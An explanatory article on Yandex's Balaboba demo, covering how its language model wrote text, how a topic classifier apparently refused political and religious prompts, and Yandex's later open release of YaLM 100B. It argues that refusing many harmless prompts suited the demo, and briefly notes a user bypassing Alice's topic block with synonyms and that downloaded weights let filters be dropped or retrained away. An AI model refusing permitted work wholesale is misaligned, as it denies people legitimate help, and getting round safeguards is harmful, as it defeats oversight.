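# Yandex Balaboba: the 2021 text generator that refused political and religious prompts

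## What Balaboba was and how it wrote text

Balaboba (Балабоба) was a free web demo by the Russian technology company Yandex. A visitor typed a few words and a language model continued the text with a short story, a recipe, a mock proverb or more text of the same kind. A language model is software that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by making this prediction repeatedly. On some subjects, including politics and religion, the demo showed a fixed message instead of continuing the text.

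Yandex launched its search engine in 1997, and by 2021 it was the most widely used in Russia, ahead of Google. The company also ran taxi, map, food delivery and email services, and had offered a voice assistant, Alice (Алиса), since October 2017. Its parent company, Yandex N.V., was registered in the Netherlands and listed on Nasdaq, but its main business and most of its users were in Russia.

The demo's name is an invented word. It will remind Russian speakers of *балабол*, a colloquial and slightly unkind term for someone who talks a lot without saying much, and of the verb *балаболить*, to prattle.

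Accounts of Balaboba usually place its launch in June 2021, though Yandex's own explainer of the demo gives no launch date. Balaboba ran on a model from YaLM ("Yet another Language Model"), Yandex's family of language models at the time. In June 2022 the Yandex developer Mikhail Khrushchev wrote that the company had been using YaLM in Alice and in its search engine for "more than a year", as the trade site Russian Search News reported. YaLM was therefore in use by the middle of 2021, which is consistent with a June launch.

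Russian readers already knew machine-made nonsense before Balaboba launched. In January 2021 Meduza (2021), a Russian-language news outlet, interviewed the creator of "Neural Meduza", a Twitter account that had spent a year turning the outlet's real headlines into absurd fake ones. In one, the ruble's exchange rate fell into the Atlantic Ocean, and in another, Putin promised to speed up "the battle with St. Petersburg". A program that imitates news headlines will eventually mention politicians without being asked. Balaboba instead let visitors choose the subject, and its page carried the name of Yandex, a very large company.

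### Predicting the next word

Yandex explains the principle with a nursery rhyme. Given "Humpty Dumpty sat on a…", the model predicts whether the next word is "running" or "wall".

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every entry in a fixed vocabulary of many thousands of words and word fragments, and these probabilities add up to one. After "Humpty Dumpty sat on a", for example, "wall" might get 0.60, "chair" 0.08 and "running" 0.0001 (these figures are invented, but the pattern is typical). If the program picks "wall", it adds the word to the end of the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for what follows "Humpty Dumpty sat on a wall". The program writes the whole text by repeating these steps. Programs of this kind usually pick each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt (the user's text) can lead to a different continuation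 each time. Yandex's explainer does not give the rule Balaboba used to pick words.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, adjustable numbers that Yandex compares to small levers. Training starts with random parameter values, so the first guesses are worthless. The training program takes a passage from a real text, hides the continuation, and checks how much probability the model gave to the word that actually followed. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gave "wall" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6; if it gave "wall" 0.60, the penalty is about 0.5. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats the process billions of times. YaLM models have between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters.

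The training program only checks each guess against the word that came next. The model picks up grammar this way because an ungrammatical guess is nearly always wrong. Yandex says this process makes sure the text is coherent and grammatically correct, which slightly overstates it, since the program doesn't measure either quality.

YaLM is a Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its main advantage is that the model can use any earlier word in the passage when it scores possible next words. "Sat on a" could lead to a chair, a bench or a committee, but "Humpty Dumpty" at the start of the line makes "wall" the most likely next word.

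Multiplying the step-by-step probabilities gives a score for a whole sentence:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here the upright bar means "given the words before". The Moscow State University researcher Тихомиров (2025), in *Большие языковые модели* ("Large Language Models"), asks which is more plausible, "I ate a fried nail" or "I ate a fried steak". In Russian they share their first three words, so their first three factors are identical. They differ only in the last factor, which is the probability of "nail" or "steak" following those words.

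"Steak" gets the highest probability because people often write about eating steak, and they write about it because they eat it. Much of what looks like knowledge in a language model comes from text in this way. Тихомиров also gives a sentence with a blank for the name of the first person in space. "Gagarin" will score high because a great many Russian pages complete the sentence that way, but the model doesn't look up the answer. If the blank were for the first person to cross Lake Baikal on a tractor, the model would still have to spread its probabilities over the vocabulary, and some name would still rank highest, in an equally smooth sentence. Training penalizes the model less for a falsehood that people often write than for a truth that hardly anyone writes.

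*SE::Yandex::Balaboba*, A-Parser's manual for a tool that collects the demo's output in bulk, includes a sample that shows how this can make a story contradict itself. Given the prompt "Жили были", the Russian "once upon a time", Balaboba wrote about three little pigs, brothers who each had a house and who helped one another in everything. Heavy snow falls and the brothers decide to shelter indoors. A hungry grey wolf comes round the corner and sees that the houses have no doors, but two sentences later he opens the door. Each sentence is good Russian and follows well enough from the one before it, and a wolf in such a story generally does open the door at that point. The manual covers a later version of the demo, which also wrote English, but the method itself causes this weakness, even if larger models make such mistakes less often.

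PyPI's *Wrapper for Yandex Balaboba*, the page for an add-on that let other programs call the demo, warns that the network "doesn't really know what it's saying" and can therefore say anything. It asks users to make sure the texts they share are not offensive or illegal.

Balaboba's model also lacked the training that makes a chatbot answer questions. When Yandex added its newer model, YandexGPT, to Alice in 2023, it described a second stage of training on hundreds of thousands of well-written responses, and presented this as a difference from earlier language models. Without such a stage, a model treats a question as the opening of a text to continue, so it may write an answer or add a second question, as the writer of a forum post might.

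### The training text

Yandex had an advantage over most makers of language models because its search engine had already collected and indexed a large part of the Russian-language web. Yandex says it trained YaLM on terabytes of text from these pages, including Wikipedia articles, news pieces, books, and posts on social media sites and forums. One terabyte holds roughly 75 billion Russian words, at two bytes for each Cyrillic letter. The trade site Russian Search News wrote that the YaLM models Yandex used for search in 2021 were trained on several terabytes. It equated this with "the entire Russian Internet", which is probably an exaggeration.

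Yandex removed repetitive, unfinished or unnatural-sounding texts from this mass so as not to overload the model. A page that repeats one phrase forty times to attract search traffic, for example, would train the model to repeat itself, whatever the phrase was about. These are all defects of form, and the list of removed texts does not include political or religious ones.

The explainer is short and written for the general public, so Yandex may have filtered other material without mentioning it there. It also dates from after June 2022, when a later model ran the demo. But news and forums contain a lot of politics, and a model trained on them had ample material for continuing a sentence about a president or a church. Based on Yandex's account, the demo's refusals do not seem to result from gaps in what the model had learned.

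### Styles and learning from a few examples

Visitors to Balaboba could choose a style, such as short stories, recipes, instructions or folk wisdom, or leave the text unstyled. One or two words were enough to start. According to Russian Search News, visitors could also enter a film's name and get a plot, though the method did nothing to ensure that it matched the film. The site suggested using the results as product descriptions for an online shop or ideas for advertising, or sending them to friends.

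YaLM could learn each style from a handful of examples, so Balaboba did not need a separate model for each one, trained on thousands of recipes or proverbs. Yandex calls this ability YaLM's main feature and says a new kind of text requires from five to a few dozen examples. For folk wisdom, the company says it showed the model only a few well-known sayings, including "better late than never."

The simplest way to do this is to place the examples in front of the user's words, where the user does not see them. Suppose a visitor types "Whoever feeds the cat". On its own, that could open a note to the neighbours, and a likely continuation is a request to stop because the animal is on a diet. Now suppose the program passes the model this instead:

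> Folk wisdom: Better late than never.
> Folk wisdom: Measure seven times, cut once.
> Folk wisdom: The slower you ride, the further you get.
> Folk wisdom: Whoever feeds the cat

The model still has to find a likely next word, but the text so far is now a list of proverbs, whose lines are usually short, general and limited to a single thought. Words that would finish a saying therefore become more likely, and words that would begin a request to the neighbours become less likely. The result might be "Whoever feeds the cat should not count the mice." (The example is invented, but the mechanism is standard.) The model is then likely to start a new line with "Folk wisdom:", and the program can cut the text off there and show the visitor only the last saying. The model itself has not changed. In the notation above, it now computes P(next word | examples, prompt) instead of P(next word | prompt),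 so the examples affect which words it finds likely.

Balaboba may not have worked in exactly this way. Yandex's phrase "we showed it only a few well-known examples" could also describe a brief round of extra training, which would change the model's parameters. The code on PyPI slightly favours the hidden examples. Its function for fetching the available text types is called "intros", and each request to the demo carries the number of one intro along with the user's words. "Intro" is a natural name for a passage that comes before the prompt, but a name in someone else's add-on is weak evidence. In either case, a new style took Yandex very little work, perhaps an afternoon of picking good examples.

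### YaLM in Yandex Search

Yandex was already using the same technology in practical products. On 10 June 2021 it released Y1, a large update to its search engine with more than 2,100 improvements. Yandex said the update brought in YaLM models with up to 13 billion parameters. These models generated captions for search results and ranked "quick answers", the short replies that appear above the ordinary links. They also produced up to 17% of Alice's interactive replies. Yandex said that users viewed more than 130 million unique quick answers each month.

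Yandex's search engine used YaLM alongside a separate Transformer called YATI. According to Russian Search News, YATI estimated how well a page matched a query, while YaLM wrote text. The site described the ability of such generative networks to learn new tasks without large collections of data as perhaps their most unexpected feature. This ability gave Balaboba its styles. Folk wisdom was a frivolous use of it, but Yandex also had many serious uses, because its dozens of services all needed short texts of slightly different kinds.

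The models in the search update had up to 13 billion parameters, but that figure should not be taken as Balaboba's size. Yandex gives 3 billion for the demo in an explainer written after June 2022, which describes the model as a light version of the recently released YaLM 100B. Russian Search News also gives 3 billion in its report on the bilingual version of the demo. Yandex's explainer, however, opens by calling Balaboba's model the first version of YaLM, which is hard to reconcile with its being a light version of a 2022 model. Perhaps Yandex updated the page and left an older sentence in place. Neither description establishes the size of the model that visitors used in 2021.

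Search and the demo also exposed the company to different risks. A quick answer responds to a query and usually draws on a page that the reader can open and check. Balaboba accepted any opening and added the words most likely to follow it, even if it was the first half of an insult or a slogan.

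## How Balaboba refused political and religious prompts, and why

Visitors who typed an opening about politics or religion into Balaboba got a fixed refusal message instead of a story or proverb. Yandex doesn't mention the refusals in its explainer, and Russian Search News said the demo would write "on any topic". Neither source quotes the message or gives a reason for it, so any explanation of the motive has to rest on indirect evidence.

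The manual for A-Parser, a tool that collects Balaboba's output in bulk, offers limited evidence of the check. Users can set the tool to retry when Balaboba returns an error or when it returns a "bad query" message, so the demo distinguished its own failures from prompts it would not accept. But the manual describes the bad-query message only as one about "an incorrect query", and an empty or overlong prompt might also have triggered it.

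It is unknown whether Balaboba checked its own output. A-Parser's retry setting could be a sign that it did. Retrying the same prompt would help if the demo also checked the continuation, which can differ on each attempt, but should make no difference if it checked only the prompt. It is at least as likely, though, that A-Parser's developers gave both messages a retry option without thinking much about it.

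### How a topic filter works

A topic filter blocks a text because of its subject, regardless of what the text says about it. In 2021, such filters usually relied on a classifier, a model that assigns a text to a category. Developers collect thousands of texts, pay people to label each one "sensitive" or "not sensitive", and adjust the classifier's parameters until its output mostly matches the labels. The classifier can be much smaller than the text generator because it only has to produce one number. Balaboba's filter probably worked this way, though Yandex's explainer doesn't describe the filter.

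When a visitor submits a prompt, the classifier gives it a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a threshold that the developers chose in advance, say 0.5, the program passes the prompt to the language model, which continues it. Otherwise the program shows the canned refusal and never sends the prompt to the language model.

To use invented scores, a classifier might give "The cat climbed onto" 0.01 and "The president climbed onto" 0.88. "At Patriarch's Ponds" is harder to score. Most stories set in this Moscow park would have nothing to do with religion, but its name contains a church title, and the best-known scene set there, the opening of Bulgakov's novel *The Master and Margarita*, is an argument about whether Jesus existed. The classifier might understandably give it 0.55, and the visitor would get no story. A prompt of one or two words gives a classifier very little information.

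"The president is a wise leader", "The president is a thief" and "When did the president take office?" would all get high scores, because the people who labelled the training texts judged the subject and not the opinion. A filter that judged opinions would not have suited Balaboba, where the visitor wrote only the beginning of the text. A check on the prompt can predict the subject of the finished text fairly well, but not the opinion it will express. For example, the model might continue the words of praise with "said the taxi driver, laughing", which would turn them into mockery.

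### False alarms and missed prompts

Suppose visitors send 1,000 prompts, 100 of them political (all figures in this example are invented). The filter blocks 90 of the political prompts, but also 45 of the 900 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 5%. It classifies 94.5% of all prompts correctly, but 45 of its 135 refusals, or one in three, are mistakes.

The general formula is:

share of refusals that are correct = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

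Here b is the share of prompts that are political, r is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of other prompts that it wrongly refuses. With b = 0.1, r = 0.9 and f = 0.05, two thirds of the refusals are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 prompts were political, the same filter would refuse 18 of them and 49 harmless ones, so nearly three quarters of its refusals would be mistakes. A screenshot of Balaboba refusing something silly is therefore poor evidence of what Yandex meant to block.

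The developers can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but then more political prompts get through. A wrong refusal wastes a few seconds of a visitor's time, but a missed prompt could put an insult to a president or a prophet on a page with Yandex's name on it, and one screenshot is enough to spread it. Suppose the developers treat the score p as the probability of trouble, and consider a miss 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Allowing a prompt and refusing it have the same expected harm when 19 × p = 1 − p, which gives p = 0.05. The developers should then refuse everything that scores above 0.05, including many prompts that are almost certainly harmless.

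### How other developers handled sensitive topics

Balaboba was not unusual in refusing prompts about politics and religion. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook also give both as examples of topics for a chatbot to avoid "due to their sensitive nature".

In one method, Xu and colleagues used a classifier to check both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If either failed the check, the chatbot sent a canned line that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say". In another version, it offered to change the subject to one of 1,087 safe topics. The researchers warned that too many false alarms would spoil the conversation, because a chatbot that dodges every message is inoffensive but far from engaging.

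To train a better classifier, they had crowd workers chat with the models and try to goad them into unsafe replies. This produced 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. The workers marked about 40% of the messages as offensive, and a third of those came from the chatbots. Since people and chatbots took turns, roughly a quarter of the chatbots' messages were offensive. Ordinary users would provoke a chatbot less often than these workers, but a free text box on a famous company's website will always attract some people who do it for fun.

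The Facebook researchers also considered doing without a separate classifier. A list of banned words doesn't stop a model from combining inoffensive words into an insult. If developers remove offensive text from the training data, the model doesn't train on such language, and it may copy an insult from the user's message, as the researchers' models often did with their input. That would have been a serious weakness in Balaboba, which continued the user's text. A separate classifier is easier to improve because developers can work on it without changing the chatbot. Its drawback is that anyone with a copy of the model can leave the classifier out, though visitors to Balaboba's web page couldn't.

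In June 2021, around the time of Balaboba's launch, *Assessing Political Prudence of Open-domain Chatbots* described changing the subject as the main way of handling political sensitivity. The paper calls this "safe but evasive" and says it makes a chatbot less engaging. The researchers wanted chatbots that could discuss politics responsibly and without taking sides. They proposed metrics for this and applied them to existing chatbots.

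Their goal makes sense for a chatbot, which can use its own turn in the conversation to disagree or add the other side's view. Balaboba only continued the visitor's text. If a visitor wrote the first half of a partisan speech, the most likely second half was more of the same, and a balanced reply would have failed at the task. Refusing the subject was therefore more reasonable for a program like this than it would have been for a chatbot.

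The closest Russian parallel came out in the spring of 2021, shortly before Balaboba. Skoltech's *Neural model seeks ‘inappropriateness’ to reduce chatbot awkwardness* (2021) describes a project by researchers at Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow, and the mobile operator MTS. They used 18 sensitive topics based on the advice of MTS's public relations and legal officers, whose concerns included politics, religion, drugs, gambling and suicide. They then asked people whether particular messages could harm a company's reputation, and trained a model on the answers. Skoltech says the possible uses include preventing chatbots from embarrassing the companies that run them, forum moderation and parental control.

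The project therefore treated whether a message was on a sensitive topic and whether it would do harm if a company's chatbot said it as separate questions. To take two invented examples, "You can vote from the age of 18" is political but harmless, while "People who vote for that party should lose their jobs" is political and would embarrass most companies. A follow-up, *Beyond Plain Toxic* (2022), makes the same distinction. Its abstract describes politics, sexual minorities and social injustice as provoking toxic reactions more often than cars or computing do, but does not treat every message on those subjects as inappropriate.

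By this standard Balaboba's filter was the cruder kind, since it checked only the topic. However, judging harm requires a finished message, and the filter received only an opening. Yandex could have let the model write first and then checked the result, but that would have meant running the model for texts that nobody would see.

### Reputation, self-censorship or state instruction

Yandex's assistant, Alice, had already embarrassed the company. Within weeks of Alice's launch in 2017, a user published screenshots in which it approved of shooting "enemies of the people", the Stalin-era term for victims of the purges. Alice reportedly blocked some sensitive subjects at the time, but the user got around the block with synonyms. An incident like that gives a company good reason to use a classifier rather than a list of words, and to refuse too many prompts rather than too few.

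Yandex was also cautious about things that had nothing to do with the state. The Bell's *Yandex launches its new social media network* reported that when the company tested a social network called Aura, the rules provided for deleting posts with even the most innocent slang and restricted pictures of "insects and animals whose appearance may be offensive". Aura immediately drew accusations of censorship, but it is hard to see what a government would gain from restricting such pictures.

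Yandex's advertising rules exclude politics by subject, as a topic filter does. *Political ads and promotions* bars election campaigning, politicians' websites, the promotion of opinion polls, and both endorsement and criticism of politicians. This is the current rule, so it doesn't prove what Yandex accepted in 2021. A company might also adopt such a rule under political pressure, which weakens it as evidence of an ordinary commercial motive. The Facebook research is better evidence, because Facebook's researchers also named politics and religion while working on an English-language chatbot for an American company. A developer can therefore arrive at this pair without considering Russian law or officials.

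Still, Yandex did have Russian law in view. Self-censorship means withholding content without a specific order, to avoid punishment or pressure, and by 2021 a Russian company had several reasons for it:

- **Extremism.** A law of 2002 defined extremism broadly enough to include inciting religious or social discord, and the Criminal Code punished public calls for extremist activity.
- **Insulting believers.** Since 2013, public acts intended to insult religious feelings could bring up to a year in prison, or up to three years if they took place in a place of worship. In 2017 a court in Yekaterinburg gave the blogger Ruslan Sokolovsky a suspended sentence of three and a half years, partly under this article, after he filmed himself playing Pokémon Go in a church.
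- **Disrespect for the authorities.** From March 2019, anyone who posted "indecent" expressions of clear disrespect for society, the state or its governing bodies risked a fine of 30,000 to 100,000 rubles for a first offence. A court soon fined a man in the Novgorod region 30,000 rubles for a short obscene insult to Putin on social media.

A model trained on forum posts could easily have written such an insult. These laws did not forbid politics or religion as subjects, but they were vague, and Yandex could not predict which continuations would break them. Refusing both subjects entirely was a simple way to avoid that risk.

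Yandex had also changed a product for legal reasons before. From January 2017, large news aggregators were liable for what they displayed unless it came from registered media, so Yandex's news service stopped showing unregistered outlets. *Codes of conduct for algorithmic news recommendation* (Daucé and Loveluck, 2021) reports that people had suspected the service of political bias since 2011, first during protests against electoral fraud and then during the Ukrainian crisis. Yandex's managers therefore had a decade to learn that an automated product could become a political problem.

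Fear for the company's reputation would have led to almost the same filter, which weakens this explanation. The fines were also trivial for Yandex, and it was unclear whether the law would treat a machine-written continuation, shown to one visitor, as something the company had published. Blocking and official hostility were more serious threats. The two motives are hard to separate. MTS's public relations and legal officers contributed to a single list of topics, and a similar conversation at Yandex would have covered both angry customers and prosecutors.

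If the state had told Yandex to refuse these prompts, the decision would have come from outside the company. The state had ways to influence Yandex. In 2019, when officials were worried about foreign ownership, the company set up a Public Interest Foundation with a veto over certain deals, including some that involved Russian users' data. But the veto did not cover what a text generator could write about.

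A Russian court order of 3 September 2021 is a documented example of the kind of instruction Yandex could receive. It forbade Google and Yandex to display search results for "Smart Voting", the tactical voting project of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. *A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies* (2022) compared the top results on the two search engines and found that neither fully complied. Google still prominently displayed pages connected with the opposition's sites. Yandex dropped its links to those sites, and some of its top results promoted conspiracy theories that matched the authorities' anti-Western line.

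That order named one phrase and targeted one political movement, and it left Yandex's search results lopsided. Balaboba's filter was different because it refused praise of the president as well as criticism. An official may have informally asked Yandex to keep Balaboba away from politics, and such a request might leave no trace. But there is no direct evidence of one, and the refusals can be explained without it. Not every official wanted Yandex's products to avoid politics, either. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024) reports a later complaint that Alice avoided political questions. Concern for reputation, heightened by Russian law, is the most likely explanation for Balaboba's filter.

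A simple experiment could have tested this while the demo was running, but nobody seems to have published one. A researcher would write several hundred pairs of prompts, one praising and one criticizing the same person or institution, and count the refusals. The list would include Putin, Navalny, a few foreign leaders, the Russian Orthodox Church and some religions with few followers in Russia. Similar refusal rates throughout would suggest a plain topic filter. If Balaboba had refused criticism of Putin but accepted praise of him, the case for political pressure would be much stronger. A higher refusal rate for Russian politicians than for foreign ones would prove little, since their names would appear far more often in the texts used to train a Russian classifier.

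## The release of YaLM 100B in June 2022

On 23 June 2022, about a year after Balaboba's launch, Yandex released YaLM 100B, a language model with 100 billion parameters. Its weights were open, so anyone could download them and run the model on their own computers. Yandex did not include a topic filter to stop the model from responding to political or religious prompts.

Ecosyste.ms' *yalm-100b* reproduces Yandex's GitHub description of the model. Yandex trained it for 65 days on 800 Nvidia A100 data-centre processors, using 1.7 terabytes of Russian and English text. The training run took about 1.25 million processor-hours, which would have cost about $2.5 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour. The Apache 2.0 licence allows research and commercial use and doesn't restrict what people write with the model.

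The model processed 300 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words, during training. About a quarter came from the Pile, an open English dataset, and the rest was Russian. Web pages from Yandex's search index made up 49% of the total, news 12% and books 10%. Social media dialogues, Wikipedia and other texts made up smaller shares.

Yandex filtered the web pages from about 100 terabytes down to 1. It removed near-duplicates, texts of unsuitable length, texts that were too random or too predictable, and repetitive sites such as online shops. Finally, it trained a classifier to distinguish random pages from pages that people had linked to in Russian tweets with at least one reply, and discarded the texts that scored low.

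Neither this list nor the shorter one in Yandex's explainer of Balaboba includes a filter that removes text about a particular subject. The last filter may have favoured political text, since political links tend to get replies.

### Yandex's reasons and the war

Yandex said it wanted to help other developers. Reuters' *Russia's Yandex opens public access to AI large language model* (2022) reports that Petr Popov, the chief executive of Yandex Technologies, hoped the release would "give impetus to further developing generative neural networks". Silicon Republic's *Russia’s Yandex gives public access to GPT-like large language model* (2022) quotes a blog post in which Yandex argued that only large companies can train such models, because training takes millions of dollars and years of work, and that progress could slow unless these companies shared their methods.

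Yandex also drew attention to the model's size. A day earlier, Meta had released a 66-billion-parameter model and called it the largest unrestricted open model to date. Meta's larger model, with 175 billion parameters, was available only to researchers, so Yandex could claim to have the largest open model of its kind licensed for commercial use.

Yandex released YaLM 100B at a difficult time for the company. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Nasdaq soon suspended trading in Yandex's shares. The European Union sanctioned the deputy chief executive, Tigran Khudaverdyan, in March and the founder and chief executive, Arkady Volozh, in June (Fortune, 2022). Both men stepped down. The EU accused the company of promoting state media in its search results and removing content about the war (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Founder, CEO Resigns After Being Hit By EU Sanctions*, 2022), but it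 did not sanction Yandex itself (Interfax, *Volozh stands down as Yandex CEO following EU sanctions*, 2022). By August, more than 10% of Yandex's 19,000 employees had left.

Yandex's finances had improved by the time of the release. The company reported a net loss of 13 billion rubles for the first quarter of 2022 (Yandex, 2023) and a profit of 8.1 billion for the second (Yandex, 2022).

Yandex had an interest in open models before the war. From 2021, according to Yandex Research, the company's scientists worked with hundreds of others on BLOOM, an open multilingual model. The war may have made releasing YaLM 100B more attractive, because a company in Yandex's position would have welcomed good news abroad and a chance to show programmers that it still did interesting work. But Yandex gave neither as a reason, and there is no direct evidence that the war had this effect.

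### The light version in Balaboba

Balaboba came before YaLM 100B and did not run on it, though Yandex later called the demo's 3-billion-parameter model a "light version" of YaLM 100B. Yandex's *Press Releases* (2022) dates the announcement of the bilingual Russian-English demo to 30 August 2022.

It is unclear what "light version" means. Russian Search News reported that the demo's model was trained on equal proportions of Russian and English text, whereas YaLM 100B's training text was about three quarters Russian. Yandex therefore seems to have trained the small model on its own mix of text, rather than only trimming the large one. That mix may have included text written by YaLM 100B, a common way to improve a small model, but Yandex doesn't mention doing this.

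The difference in size helps explain why a free demo would use the smaller model. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the parameters take up this much memory:

100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 GB

3 billion × 2 bytes = 6 GB

The first figure matches Yandex's instructions, which specify about 200 GB of graphics-processor memory. Yandex tested the model on four 80 GB A100s and on eight older 32 GB V100s. The small model would fit on a single gaming graphics card, with some memory left for the text being processed.

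The large model is also slower or more expensive to run. Producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so YaLM 100B needs about 200 billion operations and the small model about 6 billion. Yandex would have had to pay for about 33 times as much computation to generate the same amount of text, and Balaboba was free. That cost would have been a sufficient reason to choose the small model, though the company has not said that it was the reason.

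### Filtering a service and filtering a model

Balaboba's filter was part of a web service on Yandex's servers, and the YaLM 100B weights do not include it. When people run the model on their own machines, their prompts go to it unfiltered unless they add a filter themselves.

Yandex's search engine worked similarly that spring. In May 2022, the independent Russian news outlet Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022) reported that Yandex had removed links to the outlet's website from search results and showed a notice citing Russian law. Links to the outlet's Telegram channel still appeared for people who used a VPN or typed an exact combination of words. Yandex evidently still had those links in its index but withheld them from most users in Russia.

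Developers can also build refusals into the model itself by training it on examples in which it declines certain requests. Anyone who downloads such a model gets the refusals too, and has to retrain it or find prompts that get around them. YaLM 100B probably had no such training, since Yandex's description mentions only training on ordinary text. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested YaLM 100B and 29 other models, and did not count it among those with extra training to follow instructions.

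The GitHub repository holds the licence, the code for downloading and running the model, and example scripts for generating text. Yandex's *yalm-100b*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, adds the weights and training logs. Neither lists a topic filter. The model card, Yandex's *YaLM 100B*, briefly describes the model's size and training. Neither the card nor the longer description on GitHub gives guidance on safety or suitable uses, although the unofficial add-on for Balaboba came with a warning.

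A warning would not have bound anyone. Model cards often list uses that the developer considers out of scope, but Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that they are not enforceable contracts. A licence can go further. BLOOM was released in July 2022 under a licence that forbids certain uses, such as spreading false information to harm people. Yandex could have chosen similar terms, although it would have had little chance of enforcing them against someone who ran the model privately.

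Yandex has not explained why it restricted a small model and published a much larger one without a filter, so the following reasons are inferences. Anyone with a browser could use Balaboba, and its output appeared on a Yandex page. Language models also tend to continue a nasty opening with more nasty text, which Liang and colleagues found in every model they tested, using English prompts. YaLM 100B needed hardware that very few people owned, and its output appeared outside Yandex's site.

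The legal risks probably differed as well. From March 2022, spreading what the authorities considered false information about the Russian armed forces could bring up to 15 years in prison. If Balaboba had continued a sentence about the war, Yandex would have produced the text on its own server and shown it on its own page. With YaLM 100B, the person who ran the model and published the result would have been easier to blame, though Yandex might still have had to explain its role.

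It is also possible that nobody at Yandex compared the two decisions. Researchers at the time usually published models of this kind without topic filters, as the research group EleutherAI had done with GPT-NeoX-20B earlier that year. The people responsible for a public web page followed different customs and quite possibly answered to a public relations department.

The release makes it less likely that Balaboba's filter was part of a broader effort to keep Russian language models away from politics. If Yandex had wanted that in 2022, it probably would not have published a model 33 times larger with no filter. The release is weaker evidence about what the state wanted, because officials may not have noticed the model.

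### Reception and replacement

The model attracted interest, but it is hard to tell how many people used it. Ecosyste.ms counted about 3,700 GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark, and about 300 copies of the repository. Hugging Face does not track the model's downloads. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one commenter called the model "prohibitively expensive to play around with" and another found it suspicious that Yandex had not published benchmark results.

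Liang and colleagues at Stanford University knew of no public results for YaLM 100B before their own evaluation, HELM. They gave all 30 models the same tests and prompts, usually with five worked examples. For this evaluation, YaLM 100B ran on eight A100 processors and used about 2,200 processor-hours.

YaLM 100B did badly. The researchers compared the models in pairs on each test and counted how often each was the more accurate of the two. YaLM 100B won fewer than 25% of its comparisons. The ten most accurate models all had at least 50 billion parameters, and YaLM 100B was the only model known to be that large outside the top ten.

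The researchers suggested that Yandex's emphasis on Russian might explain the poor results, since the tests were all in English. Only about 75 billion of the model's 300 billion training tokens were English. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because BLOOM's developers used text in 46 languages and Tsinghua University trained its GLM model on both Chinese and English, yet both models made the top ten. The wording and layout of the prompts could also have mattered, because HELM found large effects from both. On one test, the accuracy of Meta's largest model fell from 79.1% to 30.2% when the researchers presented the answer choices together instead of separately. The tests did not measure how well YaLM 100B wrote Russian, its main language.

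The best-known Russian results are for a smaller YaLM model. *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2024) called YaLM 100B the largest publicly available Russian language model, but its results table instead lists a YaLM model with 3.3 billion parameters. That model scored 71.1 on Russian SuperGLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks on which people scored 81.1. It came second among the models, behind the researchers' own FRED-T5-XL, which scored 75.2 and was about half its size.

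The smaller YaLM model used P-tuning, which trains a short series of numbers placed before the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It is close in size to Balaboba's model, but there is no evidence that they were the same, and a good score on these tasks would not mean that a model wrote more sensible stories.

YaLM 100B is now mainly of historical interest. Yandex last changed the model's GitHub repository in July 2023. By then the model had a successor, YandexGPT, which Interfax's *Yandex to open YandexGPT to testing for business customers* (2023) described as "YaLM 2.0". Yandex offered YandexGPT to businesses through its cloud platform, first as a test and later to customers worldwide (Yandex, 2023). These customers sent their prompts to Yandex's servers, as Balaboba's visitors had, so the company could again check both the prompts and the responses.

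## Refusals in Yandex's later AI products, 2022 to 2026

Yandex's explainer of Balaboba did not mention the refusals, but the company later published a similar rule for another product. Shedevrum, an app launched in April 2023, generates images from users' prompts and, since June 2023, has also generated text with YandexGPT. On the app's help page, Yandex bars prompts about real people, politics, religion, cruelty, violence and explicit content, and advises users to delete the offending words and try again. This list comes from the current page and may have been different in 2023.

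The rule covers whole subjects, as Balaboba's filter did. Yandex had more reason for caution with Shedevrum, however, because the app shows users' posts in a public feed and Yandex owns all rights to the generated content.

No announcement or date of Balaboba's closure seems to survive. Programmers last updated two add-ons for the demo on GitHub, the code-sharing site, on 29 July 2023, and a Telegram bot that used it on 29 March 2024. These dates don't show when Balaboba closed, because people abandon add-ons while a service still works and sometimes tidy up their code after it has stopped.

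By then Yandex had a much better text generator, YandexGPT, which it added to its assistant, Alice, on phones, smart speakers and televisions on 17 May 2023. Users switched it on by saying "Alice, let's get creative!", and Yandex warned that the model might make factual errors. Since October 2025 Alice has used a newer family of models, Alice AI.

Sensitive topics became riskier for Yandex when its products moved from continuing users' text to answering their questions. Balaboba could write something offensive about a war, but Alice could give a wrong answer to a factual question, and by 2023 a wrong answer about the war in Ukraine could be a crime in Russia.

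### The law on "false information"

On 4 March 2022, eight days after the invasion began, Russia made it a crime to publicly spread "knowingly false information" about the use of its armed forces. The basic offence carried a fine or up to three years in prison, and parliament raised the maximum to five years in 2023. People who used their official position, acted as a group or acted for profit faced five to ten years, or ten to fifteen if the offence had "grave consequences". A companion law punished "discrediting" the army with a fine for a first offence and possible prison for a second within a year.

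In practice, courts treated the Defence Ministry's account as the truth. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for talking on YouTube about Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian troops had killed hundreds of civilians. An accurate answer to "What happened in Bucha?" could therefore lead to prosecution.

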